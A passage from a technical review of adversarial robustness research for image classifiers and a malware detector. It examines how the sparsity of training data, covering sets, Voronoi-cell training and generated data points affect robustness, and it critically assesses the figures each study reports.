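So these networks probably learned to ignore background values up to roughly the highest one in their training data, and little beyond. This is good evidence that the protection is local, but weaker evidence for sparsity as a general explanation, because adding a million more digits on black backgrounds would not remove the weakness. Adding digits on grey backgrounds might remove it, and their labels would still be correct, since a grey background doesn't turn a 3 into an 8.

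Even then, some of the fragility might remain. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) edited the training images in the same way as the test images and trained new networks on them, so the two sets matched in style. Robustness still fell as they blurred the edges of MNIST digits and rose as they pushed CIFAR-10's pixel values towards 0 and 1, while ordinary networks stayed about as accurate as before. In the extreme case, when they rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1, a certified network had a robust error of at most 3%, compared with 37.7% for the same method on the original digits.

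Ding and colleagues also give an example in which a lack of training data can't be the problem. Images are spread evenly over all possible pixel values, and the class depends on whether one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5. An attacker with an L∞ limit of 8/255 can defeat a perfect classifier on about 6% of images. If the class instead depends on the average brightness of all 3,072 values, the figure is at least 92%, because the attacker can shift every value at once. Ding and colleagues tested class separation, the number of samples and network size as explanations for their results on real images, but found no complete explanation.

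### Errors close to almost every point

A network can be fragile nearly everywhere even after training on tens of millions of examples. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions with radii 1 and 1.3. The network must tell which sphere a point is on. These spheres are the data itself, not covering spheres drawn around training points.

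A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points, made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack then moved points only along their own sphere, so their true class could not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, it found errors at an average distance of 0.18. That is very close for this space, where the nearest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

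Gilmer and colleagues proved that a small error rate forces errors to be nearby. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The proof asks how the errors could be arranged to keep them as far as possible from everything else. The best arrangement packs them into a single cap around one pole. But in high dimensions almost all of a sphere's area lies near the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area reaches nearly that far.

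For n = 500, the formula gives a distance of about 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.21 at one in a million, so cutting the errors 10,000-fold only roughly doubles the distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, and all came close to this limit.

More data did solve the problem for one of the designs in the experiment, which can only draw an ellipsoid as its boundary, a shape that suits the task. After a million training points, more than 300 of the 500 numbers that set the ellipsoid's shape were still wrong, and attacks succeeded. After 50 million, all 500 were right and no adversarial examples remained. The extra data helped by correcting the shape of the boundary everywhere. It hardly filled any gaps, because in 500 dimensions, 50 times as many points shorten the typical distance from a new point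 to its nearest training point only from about 1.26 to 1.23.

The bound doesn't apply directly to photographs or even to digits. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of the images and is, on average, 6.59 away from an image. The errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away. Geometry alone therefore doesn't force real networks to be as fragile as they are.

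### How much of image space a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues measured the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. To sample the set for "truck", they started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient steps until the network gave "truck" a probability above 90%. They repeated this up to a million times and estimated the dimension of the resulting collection of images in two ways.

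The participation ratio counts the directions in which the images vary substantially:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Here λⱼ is the variance along the j-th direction. If images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. The other estimate compares each image's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In two dimensions the second is typically 41% farther away, and in 20 dimensions only about 3.5%. With too few samples this estimate is too low, so for the networks it is a lower bound.

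The figure of 3,060 dimensions for a standard CIFAR-10 network's set is its participation ratio. By the same measure, real photographs of a class have only about 10 dimensions, and the sets of the most robust networks still have about 250. The neighbour estimate gives about 20 for photographs, at least 500 for the standard network and about 150 for the most robust ones. Within a single network, the classes with the smallest sets produce the most recognisable samples. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, sampling produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer for classes with participation ratios between 80 and 140, while nearly all the other samples looked like noise.

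Larger images gave the same result. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the set for "a photo of a bedroom" filled more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and so did the set for a string of random letters.

A set that fills almost the whole space passes close to every image. Salvatore and colleagues use a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a D-dimensional space. They show that the squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid includes a term (D − d)/6, which shrinks as d grows. The distances they measured for real networks behaved similarly.

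On this account, a standard network classifies far too many images as "truck", and adding pictures of trucks doesn't directly correct that. Adding pictures of dogs can, if training also attacks them and keeps the label "dog", because each attacked dog removes a little of the truck region around it. Salvatore and colleagues think generated training images help in this way, by bringing the sets of images that the network assigns to each class closer to the real data. Correcting the parts of the truck region far from any photograph would take a different kind of training point, such as the noise images that Paknezhad and colleagues add. No feasible number of points could cover a region with 3,000 dimensions, so any benefit there has to come from generalisation.

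Weaknesses in the measurements probably exaggerate the trend. Sampling starts from noise, and a tiny adjustment is enough for a standard network to reach 90% confidence, so the samples are still mostly noise. A million images of pure random noise would score about 3,063. The 90% threshold also excludes many real photographs from robust networks' sets, because these networks typically give only 60–70% confidence to test images they classify correctly. This alone would make their sets look smaller.

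An earlier study that shares two of its authors found the opposite trend. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) cut random flat slices through image space and recorded how many dimensions a slice needed before it contained an image of the target class. Needing fewer dimensions means the class region is larger. Networks with larger regions were more accurate and more robust to random noise and 15 kinds of image corruption. The regions also grew as the training set grew from 250 images to 50,000.

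The two results can both be true, since Fort and colleagues didn't test adversarial attacks. But they make it hard to treat dimension as the cause of fragility, and they are evidence against the idea that more data alone shrinks the regions. If more data does shrink them in adversarial training, the attacks and their labels are probably the reason.

### Rare images, hard images and overlapping classes

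An image far from the training data may be rare, hard to recognise, or similar to another class. Adding more points could safely fill the gap only when the problem is rarity.

Some of the difficulty seems to come from the image itself. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) measured how rare successful perturbations are around each image for an ordinarily trained network. That rarity predicted, with a modest 67% precision, which images an adversarially trained network would get right. If the two networks learned from the same images, though, gaps in that shared training data could partly explain the result.

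The survey by Xiong and colleagues covers two more attempts to separate the causes. Naseer and colleagues found that differences in density between classes predict differences in robustness better than the number of images does. However, they identified low-density classes by how small a perturbation it took to cause errors, so their measure of density is close to a measure of robustness. Zhang and Evans estimated the highest robustness any classifier could reach on CIFAR-10. When they accounted for which images have uncertain labels, their estimate came closer to what real networks achieve. Some of the remaining fragility may therefore come from ambiguous images, which more data would not make clearer.

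The most informative experiment is by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*. They used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each. They called a training image atypical if leaving it out of training lowered the chance of classifying it correctly by more than 15 percentage points. About 40% of the training images were atypical. They then selected the test images whose classification depended in the same way on one of these atypical training images. Each of these test images has at least one very similar image in the training set, but probably few others.

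During adversarial training, clean accuracy on the atypical test images rose to about 40%, while robust accuracy stayed near 10%, so about a quarter of the correctly classified images also withstood attack. For typical images, clean accuracy was 85% and robust accuracy was 44%, so about half did. Comparing these fractions accounts for some of the difference in difficulty between the two groups, and a large gap remains. The gap fits the sparsity explanation, in which one similar training image can be enough for a correct answer but is rarely enough for a robust one. It does not prove that explanation, because Xu and colleagues define atypical images by how a network handles them, and an ambiguous image can meet the same definition.

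Xu and colleagues also trained networks without the atypical images. Clean accuracy on typical test images rose from 85% to 92%, and robust accuracy rose from 44% to 52%. Removing these images had no such effect in ordinary training. The researchers attribute the difference to atypical images that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. Adversarial training teaches the network to label everything within ε of that image "plate", so it misclassifies some apples. Almost all CIFAR-100 labels are correct, so even a real photograph with the right label can reduce robustness elsewhere if it lies too close to another class.

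## Experiments that choose training points to cover the data

The covering theorems require training points so close together that the balls around them leave no gaps. Chen and Selvan built a procedure that picks the smallest such set from existing data. It worked well on a toy dataset, but on real images a random selection of the same size gave more robust networks. Other researchers either kept all the training points and changed the region around each one, or counted how many different attacks were used on a model during training.

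### Finding the smallest cover

For a given radius η, Chen and Selvan look for the finite covering with the fewest points, which they call a minimal finite covering. Their algorithm chooses only among existing data points.

The algorithm needs to know only which pairs of data points lie within η of each other. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if points i and j are that close and 0 if they are not, and let sⱼ be 1 if the cover includes point j and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is then

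$$\min \sum_j s_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j a_{ij}s_j\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The inequality for data point i requires at least one chosen point within η of it. In the earlier example, the data points are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and η = 1. The inequality for 0 requires choosing 0 or 1, and the inequality for 4 requires choosing 3 or 4, so one point isn't enough. Choosing 1 and 3 satisfies all five inequalities.

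This is an integer program, which Chen and Selvan solve with Gurobi, a commercial solver. Large cases can take impractically long, but the size of the problem depends on the number of images, not the number of pixels in each.

If only k training points can be used, the goal is instead to find the smallest radius at which they can cover the data. Chen and Selvan find it by bisection. They take the radius halfway between one that is too small and one that is large enough, and use the solver to check whether k points can cover the data at that radius. Each check halves the interval, and they stop when it is no longer than 0.00001.

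The cover depends only on distances between data points, not on a network, so the same cover works for every model trained on the data. Changing the norm changes the distances and usually the cover.

### What the cover guarantees

Training on a cover uses the larger radius ε + η, as in the earlier example. Chen and Selvan also give each chosen point a weight q, the number of original data points within η of it. With N original points and a cover C, their generalised adversarial loss is

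$$G(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\in C} q_x\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon+\eta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

They prove that G is never smaller than the ordinary adversarial loss on all N points with radius ε. The ε-ball around any original point fits inside the larger ball around a chosen point of the same class, so the worst loss in the small ball can't exceed the worst loss in the large one. In the example, the points 1 and 3 each get a weight of 3. The weights add up to 6 for five data points because both balls contain the point 2. Counting that point twice makes the bound looser, but it still holds because the loss is never negative.

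The bound holds for any weights θ, so a network that reaches a low G is also robust on the full training set. It doesn't guarantee that a network can reach a low G, and it doesn't apply to new inputs. It requires that the larger balls around points of different classes don't overlap.

The cover consists of real points, so each chosen point keeps its original label. Wrong labels can still arise around the chosen points, because training gives everything within ε + η of a point that point's label. A cover could be smaller if its points could be placed anywhere. For data at 0 and 2 with η = 1, a single new point at 1 is enough, whereas a cover of existing points would need two. But the point halfway between two photographs is a blend of them, and somebody would have to decide how to label it.

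### Results on letters, digits and photographs

The toy dataset consists of 898 two-dimensional points that form the letters D, I, K and U. The smallest distance between letters is 0.2. Half of that is 0.1, so with ε = 0.05 the theorem allows η to be at most 0.05. At that radius, 75 points cover the data.

Adversarial training on all 898 points gave a robust accuracy of 91.7%, while training on the 75 points with the generalised loss gave 95.4%. Both networks classified every unaltered test point correctly. The result is encouraging, but the attack radius was 0.05 for the full dataset and 0.1 for the cover, so the larger radius may explain the gain. In their text, Chen and Selvan also give quite different figures for what appears to be the same comparison, 78.9% for the full data and 75.8% for the cover.

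On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the smallest radius achievable with a feasible number of points was so large that balls around different classes overlapped. Training with ε + η would have taught the network contradictory labels, so Chen and Selvan kept the weights but used the ordinary radius ε and gave up the guarantee.

They compared the covers with random selections and with dataset condensation, which replaces a dataset with a small set of synthetic images. They condensed the data by distribution matching, which adjusts the synthetic images until their features have the same statistics as those of the real images. In the table below, clean accuracy is for a network trained normally, and robust accuracy is for a separate network trained and tested with PGD under an L∞ limit of 0.1 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

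| Training set | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 98.1% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 36.2% |
| Cover, size 500 | 96.1% | 70.7% | 62.9% | 23.1% |
| Random selection, size 500 | 95.5% | 78.7% | 65.4% | 28.3% |
| Condensed, size 500 | 94.5% | 45.7% | 63.8% | 12.6% |
| Condensed, size 5,000 (MNIST) or 4,000 (CIFAR-10) | 96.0% | 53.4% | 72.9% | 13.0% |

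The cover gives clearly higher robust accuracy than the condensed sets, but lower than random selection. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ results varied so much between runs that the gap between the cover and the random set could be due to chance. The gap is much clearer under L2 attacks, with 18.6% for the cover and 24.4% for the random set. Chen and Selvan also used much smaller learning rates for the covers than for the other sets, so the choice of points isn't the only difference.

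Condensed sets seem to preserve what a network needs for accuracy but lose what it needs for robustness. Chen and Selvan use an invented dataset to show how this could happen. One input value is large and matches the class with probability p, while many other values are small but always match it. A classifier that uses the small values is always right without an attack and always wrong when an attacker reverses all of them. A classifier that uses the large value is right with probability p, attacked or not. Optimizing synthetic data only for accuracy does not favor keeping the large value.

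However, according to the survey *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), Wu and colleagues found that networks trained on condensed sets with few images per class could be more robust than networks trained on the original data. This may not contradict Chen and Selvan, who saw little difference between the small MNIST sets after ordinary training. They found a gap after adversarial training, which improved robustness far more with real images than with condensed ones.

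### Why a random selection can beat a cover

Chen and Selvan suggest that random selections reflect the distribution of the data better than covers do. The definition of a cover supports this. Suppose the data lie at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, and we can choose two points. The best cover is 2 and 20, so one unusual point makes up half of the training set. The weights in the generalised loss reduce its influence, but the network still trains on only one example from the crowded region, where most test points will be.

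Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, found the same weakness in covers built from a network's features instead of raw pixels. They used a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the data point furthest from those already chosen. They selected between 5% and 60% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and trained ordinary networks on them. The covers gave lower robust accuracy than random selections at every size. With 20% of CIFAR-10, for instance, robust accuracy was 49.7% for the cover and 54.5% for the random selection, though the cover gave slightly higher clean accuracy. The attacks were a tenth of the usual size because the networks had no adversarial training.

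Their own method instead drops the difficult images. For each image, they average the size of the loss gradient over training, and they keep the images with the lowest averages, which tend to be typical members of their class. In adversarial training with ε = 8/255, 20% of CIFAR-100 selected this way gave a robust accuracy of 19.9%, compared with 14.1% for a random 20%. On CIFAR-10 the gain was smaller, from 36.3% to 38.7%. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that removing atypical images made networks more robust on typical ones. A cover does the reverse, because it has to keep isolated images.

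The study by Ramesh and colleagues also casts doubt on the set sizes in the table above. Their network was larger than Chen and Selvan's but reached only 59% clean accuracy when trained on 2,500 random CIFAR-10 images. Chen and Selvan's 65% would be surprising for 500 images in total, so their random set may have 500 images per class.

### Selecting generated images

A cover treats all parts of the data alike. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) instead concentrates on points near the boundary between classes, while keeping some from everywhere else. This tests whether the position of synthetic points matters, though it isn't strictly a cover.

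Ghosh and colleagues started with all 50,000 real CIFAR-10 images and a pool of a million generated ones. They used an ordinary network to compute features for the generated images, then a clustering algorithm to group the images by those features. They gave priority to images almost equally far from the centres of their two nearest groups, because such images probably lie close to a class boundary.

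Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.2% without generated images and 58.4% with all one million. Adding 200,000 images chosen at random gave 54.2%, while adding 200,000 chosen by position gave 57.2%, so this selected fifth of the pool provided most of the improvement. The best mixture took 40% of its images from near the boundary and 60% from further away.

This can be reconciled with the findings of Ramesh and colleagues, who got better results by removing the images that tend to lie near a boundary. They were shrinking the real training set, so every difficult image they kept took the place of an easy one. Ghosh and colleagues kept all the real images, which already included many easy examples.

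### Replacing balls with Voronoi cells

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had shown that a nearest-neighbour classifier tolerates larger gaps between training points than ball-based training does. Their 2019 method tries to give neural networks the same advantage. It lets the attacker move a training image anywhere within its Voronoi cell, the set of all points at least as close to that image as to any other training image:

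$$\mathrm{Vor}(x)=\{x' : \|x-x'\|\le\|z-x'\|\ \text{for every other training image } z\}.$$

In the earlier example, one class has training points at 0, 2 and 10, and balls of radius 1 left a gap between 3 and 9. If the second class has a training point at 13, the Voronoi cell of 2 runs from 1 to 6 and the cell of 10 runs from 6 to 11.5, so no gap remains. The cell of 10 stops halfway to the other class, however far it extends on the other side. Voronoi cells don't require choosing ε, because the surrounding training points determine each cell's boundaries.

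In practice, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell enforce only the limits set by other classes, since a truck image that crosses into another truck's cell should still be labeled "truck". For each image, they find the ten nearest images in each of the other classes. With ten classes, this leaves 90 distances to check instead of almost 50,000. This is an approximation, because the image closest to the attack's endpoint could be one from another class that isn't among the 90.

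The attack starts at the training image and follows the gradient of the loss in small steps. It accepts a step only if the new position is at least as close to the original image as to each of the 90 others. Otherwise, it stops at the last valid position. PGD would project the point back into the allowed region and continue, but under L∞ the shape of a Voronoi cell can make this projection difficult.

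On MNIST, Voronoi training produced a network about as robust as Mądry and colleagues' up to ε = 0.3, the radius used to train theirs. At ε = 0.4, it still classified 76.3% of attacked images correctly, compared with 2.6% for theirs. Averaged over the range of attack sizes, its accuracy was 81%, and theirs was 67%.

Most of that difference comes from training on larger attacks. A Voronoi cell always contains a ball whose radius is half the distance to the nearest other training image, and that radius can be well above 0.3. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained a network with ordinary balls of radius 0.4 for 150 passes through the data, its average accuracy rose to 76%. That is still five percentage points below the result with Voronoi cells, and the network with larger balls also did worse against attacks below 0.3.

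On CIFAR-10, both methods had an average accuracy of 29%. Voronoi training did better against large attacks but gave up clean accuracy.

The results probably differ between the datasets because the method measures distance between raw pixels. Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, prove that only a nearest-neighbour classifier is right throughout the Voronoi cells of all the training points. A network that succeeds completely at Voronoi training therefore gives the same answers as a nearest-neighbour classifier. Comparing raw pixels works well for centred digits on a black background, but it misclassifies most CIFAR-10 photographs, so a network that succeeded completely at Voronoi training would misclassify them too.

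The MNIST result also needs a stronger test. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used two attacks, the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues and an iterative version of it that resembles PGD without the random start. Both can miss adversarial examples when a network's gradients are uninformative, which is the problem AutoAttack addresses. Nobody seems to have published an AutoAttack result for these networks, so 76.3% is best read as an upper bound.

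### Counting variants of malicious programs

It can be unclear whether a changed image keeps its label, but in malware detection, researchers can restrict the changes so that a malicious program stays malicious. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) represents each Windows program as a list of 22,761 ones and zeros, each showing whether the program uses a particular system function. The attacker may add functions but not remove any, so that the harmful code continues to work.

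A program that uses c of the m functions has 2 to the power m − c variants of this kind, including the original. With three functions, a program that uses only the first has four. Al-Dujaili and colleagues define the blind spots covering number as the share of these variants that the training attack generates, averaged over malicious programs:

$$\mathcal{N}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number of variants generated}}{2^{\,m-c}}\right].$$

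Computing this exactly would take too much computation, so they divided the number of distinct malicious lists that appeared during training by the number of original ones. They updated the count after every training step using a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that records approximately which items have already appeared. They used the measure to compare training methods, not to choose the variants.

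They trained six detectors on 60% of a collection of 19,000 malicious and 19,000 harmless programs. One detector had no adversarial training, and the other five were each adversarially trained with a different attack. The table shows how often malicious test programs escaped detection, first as an average over the five attacks and then for the attack that worked best.

| Attack used in training | Distinct lists per original | Average evasion | Highest evasion |
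|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 88% | 99.7% |
| Change one function per step | 1.0 | 79% | 99.5% |
| Method of Grosse and colleagues | 1.6 | 41% | 69.3% |
| Gradient steps, fixed rounding | 2.6 | 32% | 99.2% |
| Change several functions per step | 3.5 | 29% | 68.4% |
| Gradient steps, random rounding | 4.0 | 12% | 35.0% |

Average evasion falls steadily as the number of distinct lists rises. The two rounding methods make the most useful comparison, because they differ only in the rounding threshold. Both move the zeros and ones by small fractional steps and then round them back. A fixed threshold rounds similar results to the same list, while random thresholds produce more variety. Switching from fixed to random thresholds cut average evasion from 32% to 12%.

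Six detectors are too few to establish a general rule, and variety alone doesn't explain the worst cases. Training with fixed rounding exposed the detector to more variants than training with Grosse and colleagues' method, yet one attack evaded it 99.2% of the time. Four lists per original program also cover only a tiny fraction of the possible variants, so most of the detector's robustness must come from generalising from those lists.

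The most robust detector also raised more false alarms, flagging 11.8% of harmless programs as malicious, compared with 8.2% for the detector without adversarial training. Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest that adding functions can make a malicious program's list resemble that of a harmless one. The label "malicious" is still correct for the altered program, but the network learns to apply it to harmless programs with similar lists. The covering number can't be used to detect this problem because it is a count of the variants and doesn't include how close they are to harmless programs.

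## Experiments that generate points in sparse regions

Choosing among existing images can't fill a region that contains none, so several research groups have generated new points in sparse regions. They had to decide which regions count as sparse, how to generate a point there, and what label to give it. Labeling is difficult because there are few real images nearby to copy a label from. Most of these methods improved the networks in some way, but many of the experiments also changed something besides the position of the points.

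### Noise far outside the data

Paknezhad and colleagues assume that almost all of the input space is empty, so they don't search for sparse regions. They apply Gaussian noise to each pixel value separately, with a standard deviation of three times the average distance between training images, so the points land much further away than three times that distance. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the noise vector is about 3 × √3,072, or 166, times as long as the average distance.

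Paknezhad and colleagues aim to cover the space around and between the classes. They first demonstrate the idea in two dimensions, where about 5% of the noise vectors are shorter than the average distance between training points, so some new points fall between the classes. In 3,072 dimensions, almost none are that short, so the method leaves sparse regions within the data unfilled.

The noise points have no labels, so they enter only the second part of the loss:

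$$\sum_{\text{real } x} H(y, f(x)) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{all } x}\sum_{m}\frac{\lVert f(x_m)-f(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert x_m-x\rVert_2}$$

Here H is the cross-entropy between the correct label y and the network's output f(x). The second sum runs over both real images and noise points. For each one, the procedure makes several neighbours xₘ with noise a tenth as large, and the fraction measures how steeply the output changes between the point and each neighbour. If the output moves from 90% cat and 10% dog to 60% cat and 40% dog over a distance of 10, the fraction is 0.042. The weight λ sets how much flatness counts compared with correct answers.

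Paknezhad and colleagues tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes from the large photograph collection ImageNet. The table shows how many of the correctly classified test images were still classified correctly under PGD. The attack limits differ between datasets, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
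|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.02% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial training | 43.8% | 2.3% | 67.2% |
| Noise points | 4.1% | 43.6% | 0.6% |
| Noise points and adversarial training | 55.7% | 58.5% | 67.7% |

Adversarial training failed on CIFAR-10, which makes the noise points look far better by comparison. It used the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. The network withstood 80.1% of single-step attacks but only 2.3% of PGD attacks, so it had probably learned to make the single-step attack fail without becoming robust. On Imagenette, where adversarial training worked, the noise points alone gave almost no protection. Combining the two added half a percentage point, about as much as the reported uncertainty.

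The 43.6% on CIFAR-10 should also be checked with a stronger attack. A penalty on steep outputs can leave PGD with hardly any gradient to follow, a weakness AutoAttack addresses. The network's robustness also came with lower clean accuracy, 84.0% compared with 91.2% for the undefended network.

A separate experiment better isolates the effect of the noise points. Paknezhad and colleagues replaced their slope penalty with the Jacobian penalty, a slower method that flattens the output in every direction, and trained networks with and without noise points. They then ran DeepFool, an attack that estimates the smallest change to an image that alters the network's answer. Adding noise points increased that change from 3.56% to 3.98% of the image's L2 norm on CIFAR-10, and from 2.57% to 2.73% on Imagenette.

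The MNIST distances to the nearest error in this experiment, 5.6 image lengths without noise points and 10.8 with them, can't be right. If a network classifies images of two different digits correctly, its output must change somewhere on the straight line between them, which is at most about two image lengths long. Either a decimal point is misplaced or DeepFool missed much closer errors.

### Points between an image and the boundary

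Points closer to the data show something recognisable, so they need a label or some substitute for one. Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty (2022) made such points in *DE-CROP* for a case where the owner of a trained classifier shares only 1% of the training images (500 for CIFAR-10). The user can't retrain the classifier, so they put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of it.

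The protection comes from randomised smoothing. This technique adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If that answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up has p₂, no change with an L2 size below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the same bell-curve function as in Gilmer and colleagues' bound. Nayak and colleagues mostly used σ = 0.25. If only two classes compete, the right one then has to win about 84% of the noisy copies to guarantee a radius of 0.25.

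A denoiser trained on 500 images overfits badly, so Nayak and colleagues make two new images from each original. The first, a boundary sample, is an ordinary adversarial example. To make the second, an interpolated sample, they mix the classifier's raw scores for the original and the boundary sample, then adjust the original's pixels until the classifier produces the mixed scores. Suppose the scores for dog and cat are 8 and 2 for the original and 4 and 5 for the boundary sample. An equal mixture is 6 and 3.5, so the classifier still predicts "dog" for the interpolated sample. They expect few training images near the boundary, but they don't use a density measure to choose where to put the new images.

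Both new images use the classifier's scores for the original dog as their target. After the denoiser cleans a noisy copy of either image, the classifier's scores should be similar to that target.

The table shows certified accuracy at three radii. These figures don't depend on how good an attack is.

| Denoiser trained on | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 29.8% | 9.2% | 1.4% |
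| Plus boundary samples | 31.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Plus boundary and interpolated samples | 48.8% | 22.0% | 6.0% |

Boundary samples alone made little difference. Every accuracy is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests a test set of 500 images, so the drop from 9.2% to 7.8% would be seven images. The large gain came with the interpolated samples. It is tempting to credit their position, but adding them also doubled the number of generated images, and Nayak and colleagues report no run with interpolated samples alone. The generated images also brought in a new loss term, the one that compares scores, which the baseline lacks. (Two further loss terms later raised the accuracy at radius 0.25 to 27.2%.)

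Two standard ways of blending images lowered certified accuracy at radius 0, which was 27.8% without any augmentation. Mixup, which averages two whole images, lowered it to 24.2%, and cutmix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, lowered it to 19.8%. The denoiser's target was the classifier's pseudo-label for the altered image. Nayak and colleagues suspect that strong alterations cause wrong predictions, which then mislead the denoiser.

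### Points on the data manifold

Noise points and ordinary adversarial examples both lie off the data manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for errors along the manifold instead. For each class they trained a generative model with two parts, an encoder that turns an image into a short code z and a decoder that turns a code back into an image. Their attack changes the code instead of the pixels:

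$$\max_{\lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty\le\eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)$$

Here ζ is the change to the code, and η is the most that any value in the code can change. The resulting pictures look like natural variations, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar.

Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example as one that fools the classifier even though its original class is still the most probable under the true data distribution. Nobody knows that distribution, so they rely on a separate decoder for each class. A decoder trained only on sixes should generate only sixes, so its new images can be labeled "6". If the decoder is poor, these labels may be wrong. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, most of the on-manifold examples weren't very realistic.

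The search finds errors without measuring density. But on-manifold attacks succeeded less often as the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, so many of the errors probably lay in regions of the manifold with few training images.

Training on these examples reduced ordinary test error, especially with few training images. The benefit was largest on an artificial set of letters whose manifold Stutz and colleagues knew exactly. It was smaller on handwritten characters and mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the decoders matched the data less well.

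On-manifold training did not make networks robust to ordinary attacks. When Stutz and colleagues combined it with ordinary adversarial training, they gained accuracy and lost robustness. The geometry of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's tube explains why. On the artificial letters, the closest point on the manifold to an ordinary adversarial example was almost always the image it came from, so the attack had moved nearly straight off the manifold. Points that fill gaps along the manifold don't train the network to resist moves in that direction.

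Stutz and colleagues also tested placement fairly directly, though only for clean accuracy. They shifted, rotated and stretched training images, either at random or in whichever way raised the network's loss most. Training on the loss-raising versions reduced test error more than training on the random ones. Modest changes of this kind rarely alter what a picture shows, so the inherited labels were probably correct in both cases.

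*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) applies the same idea to detectors of AI-generated pictures. The method changes the random starting noise of an image generator until the detector makes a mistake. Training on the resulting images raised the detector's average score in tests of generalisation from 79.2 to 94.6, while adversarial training on pixels helped much less. The labels are unusually safe because the generator's output is an AI-generated picture whatever the starting noise. As with Stutz and colleagues' method, the gain is in generalisation and gives little evidence about robustness to pixel attacks.

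### Steering a diffusion model into sparse regions

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing some of it at each step. Without steering, it produces unusual kinds of image about as rarely as they appear in its training data. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues, 2022) steers the model towards these unusual images.

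Of all the methods here, theirs has the most explicit measure of sparsity. They take an image's features h(x) from a classifier and fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The hardness score of image x in class y is then

$$H(x,y)=\tfrac12\left[(h(x)-\mu_y)^{T}\Sigma_y^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_y)+\ln\det\Sigma_y+k\ln 2\pi\right]$$

where k is the number of features. Within a class only the first term varies. It is the squared distance from the centre of the class, measured relative to how much the class varies in each direction. A truck that looks unlike other trucks gets a high score.

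At every step, Sehwag and colleagues add two small pushes to the usual removal of noise. The first raises the hardness score. A strong push of this type produces poor images on its own, because a badly drawn truck is also unlike other trucks. The second push makes the image more realistic, using a network that distinguishes real images from generated ones. They settled on equal weights for the two.

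Steering is faster than generating images at random and keeping the rare ones. On a single A100 graphics processor, producing 5,000 images in the highest range of scores tested took 2.8 days with steering and 16.8 days with random generation. At the steered rate, a million images would take about a year and a half, though CIFAR-10's much smaller images should take less time.

Sehwag and colleagues found little sign that the model had memorised its training images, a risk when these regions contain so few of them. Generated images were on average 0.42 from their nearest training image in feature space, compared with 0.29 for real test images. They also inspected the 500 closest pairs and found no copies.

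Each image's label is the class the generator was asked to produce. In several cases the nearest real images belonged to another class. Sehwag and colleagues attribute this mismatch to poor features in regions with little training data, and judge that the generated images do show the requested class. If they are right, a pseudo-label would be a poor check in these regions, because the classifier that assigns it may have the same poor features.

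The hardness score can also rise because of a change in lighting, zoom or background, as it did for some images. Such changes don't produce a rarer kind of truck, although Zhang and colleagues' contrast experiments suggest that they can matter for robustness. Sehwag and colleagues did not test whether training on their images makes a classifier more robust.

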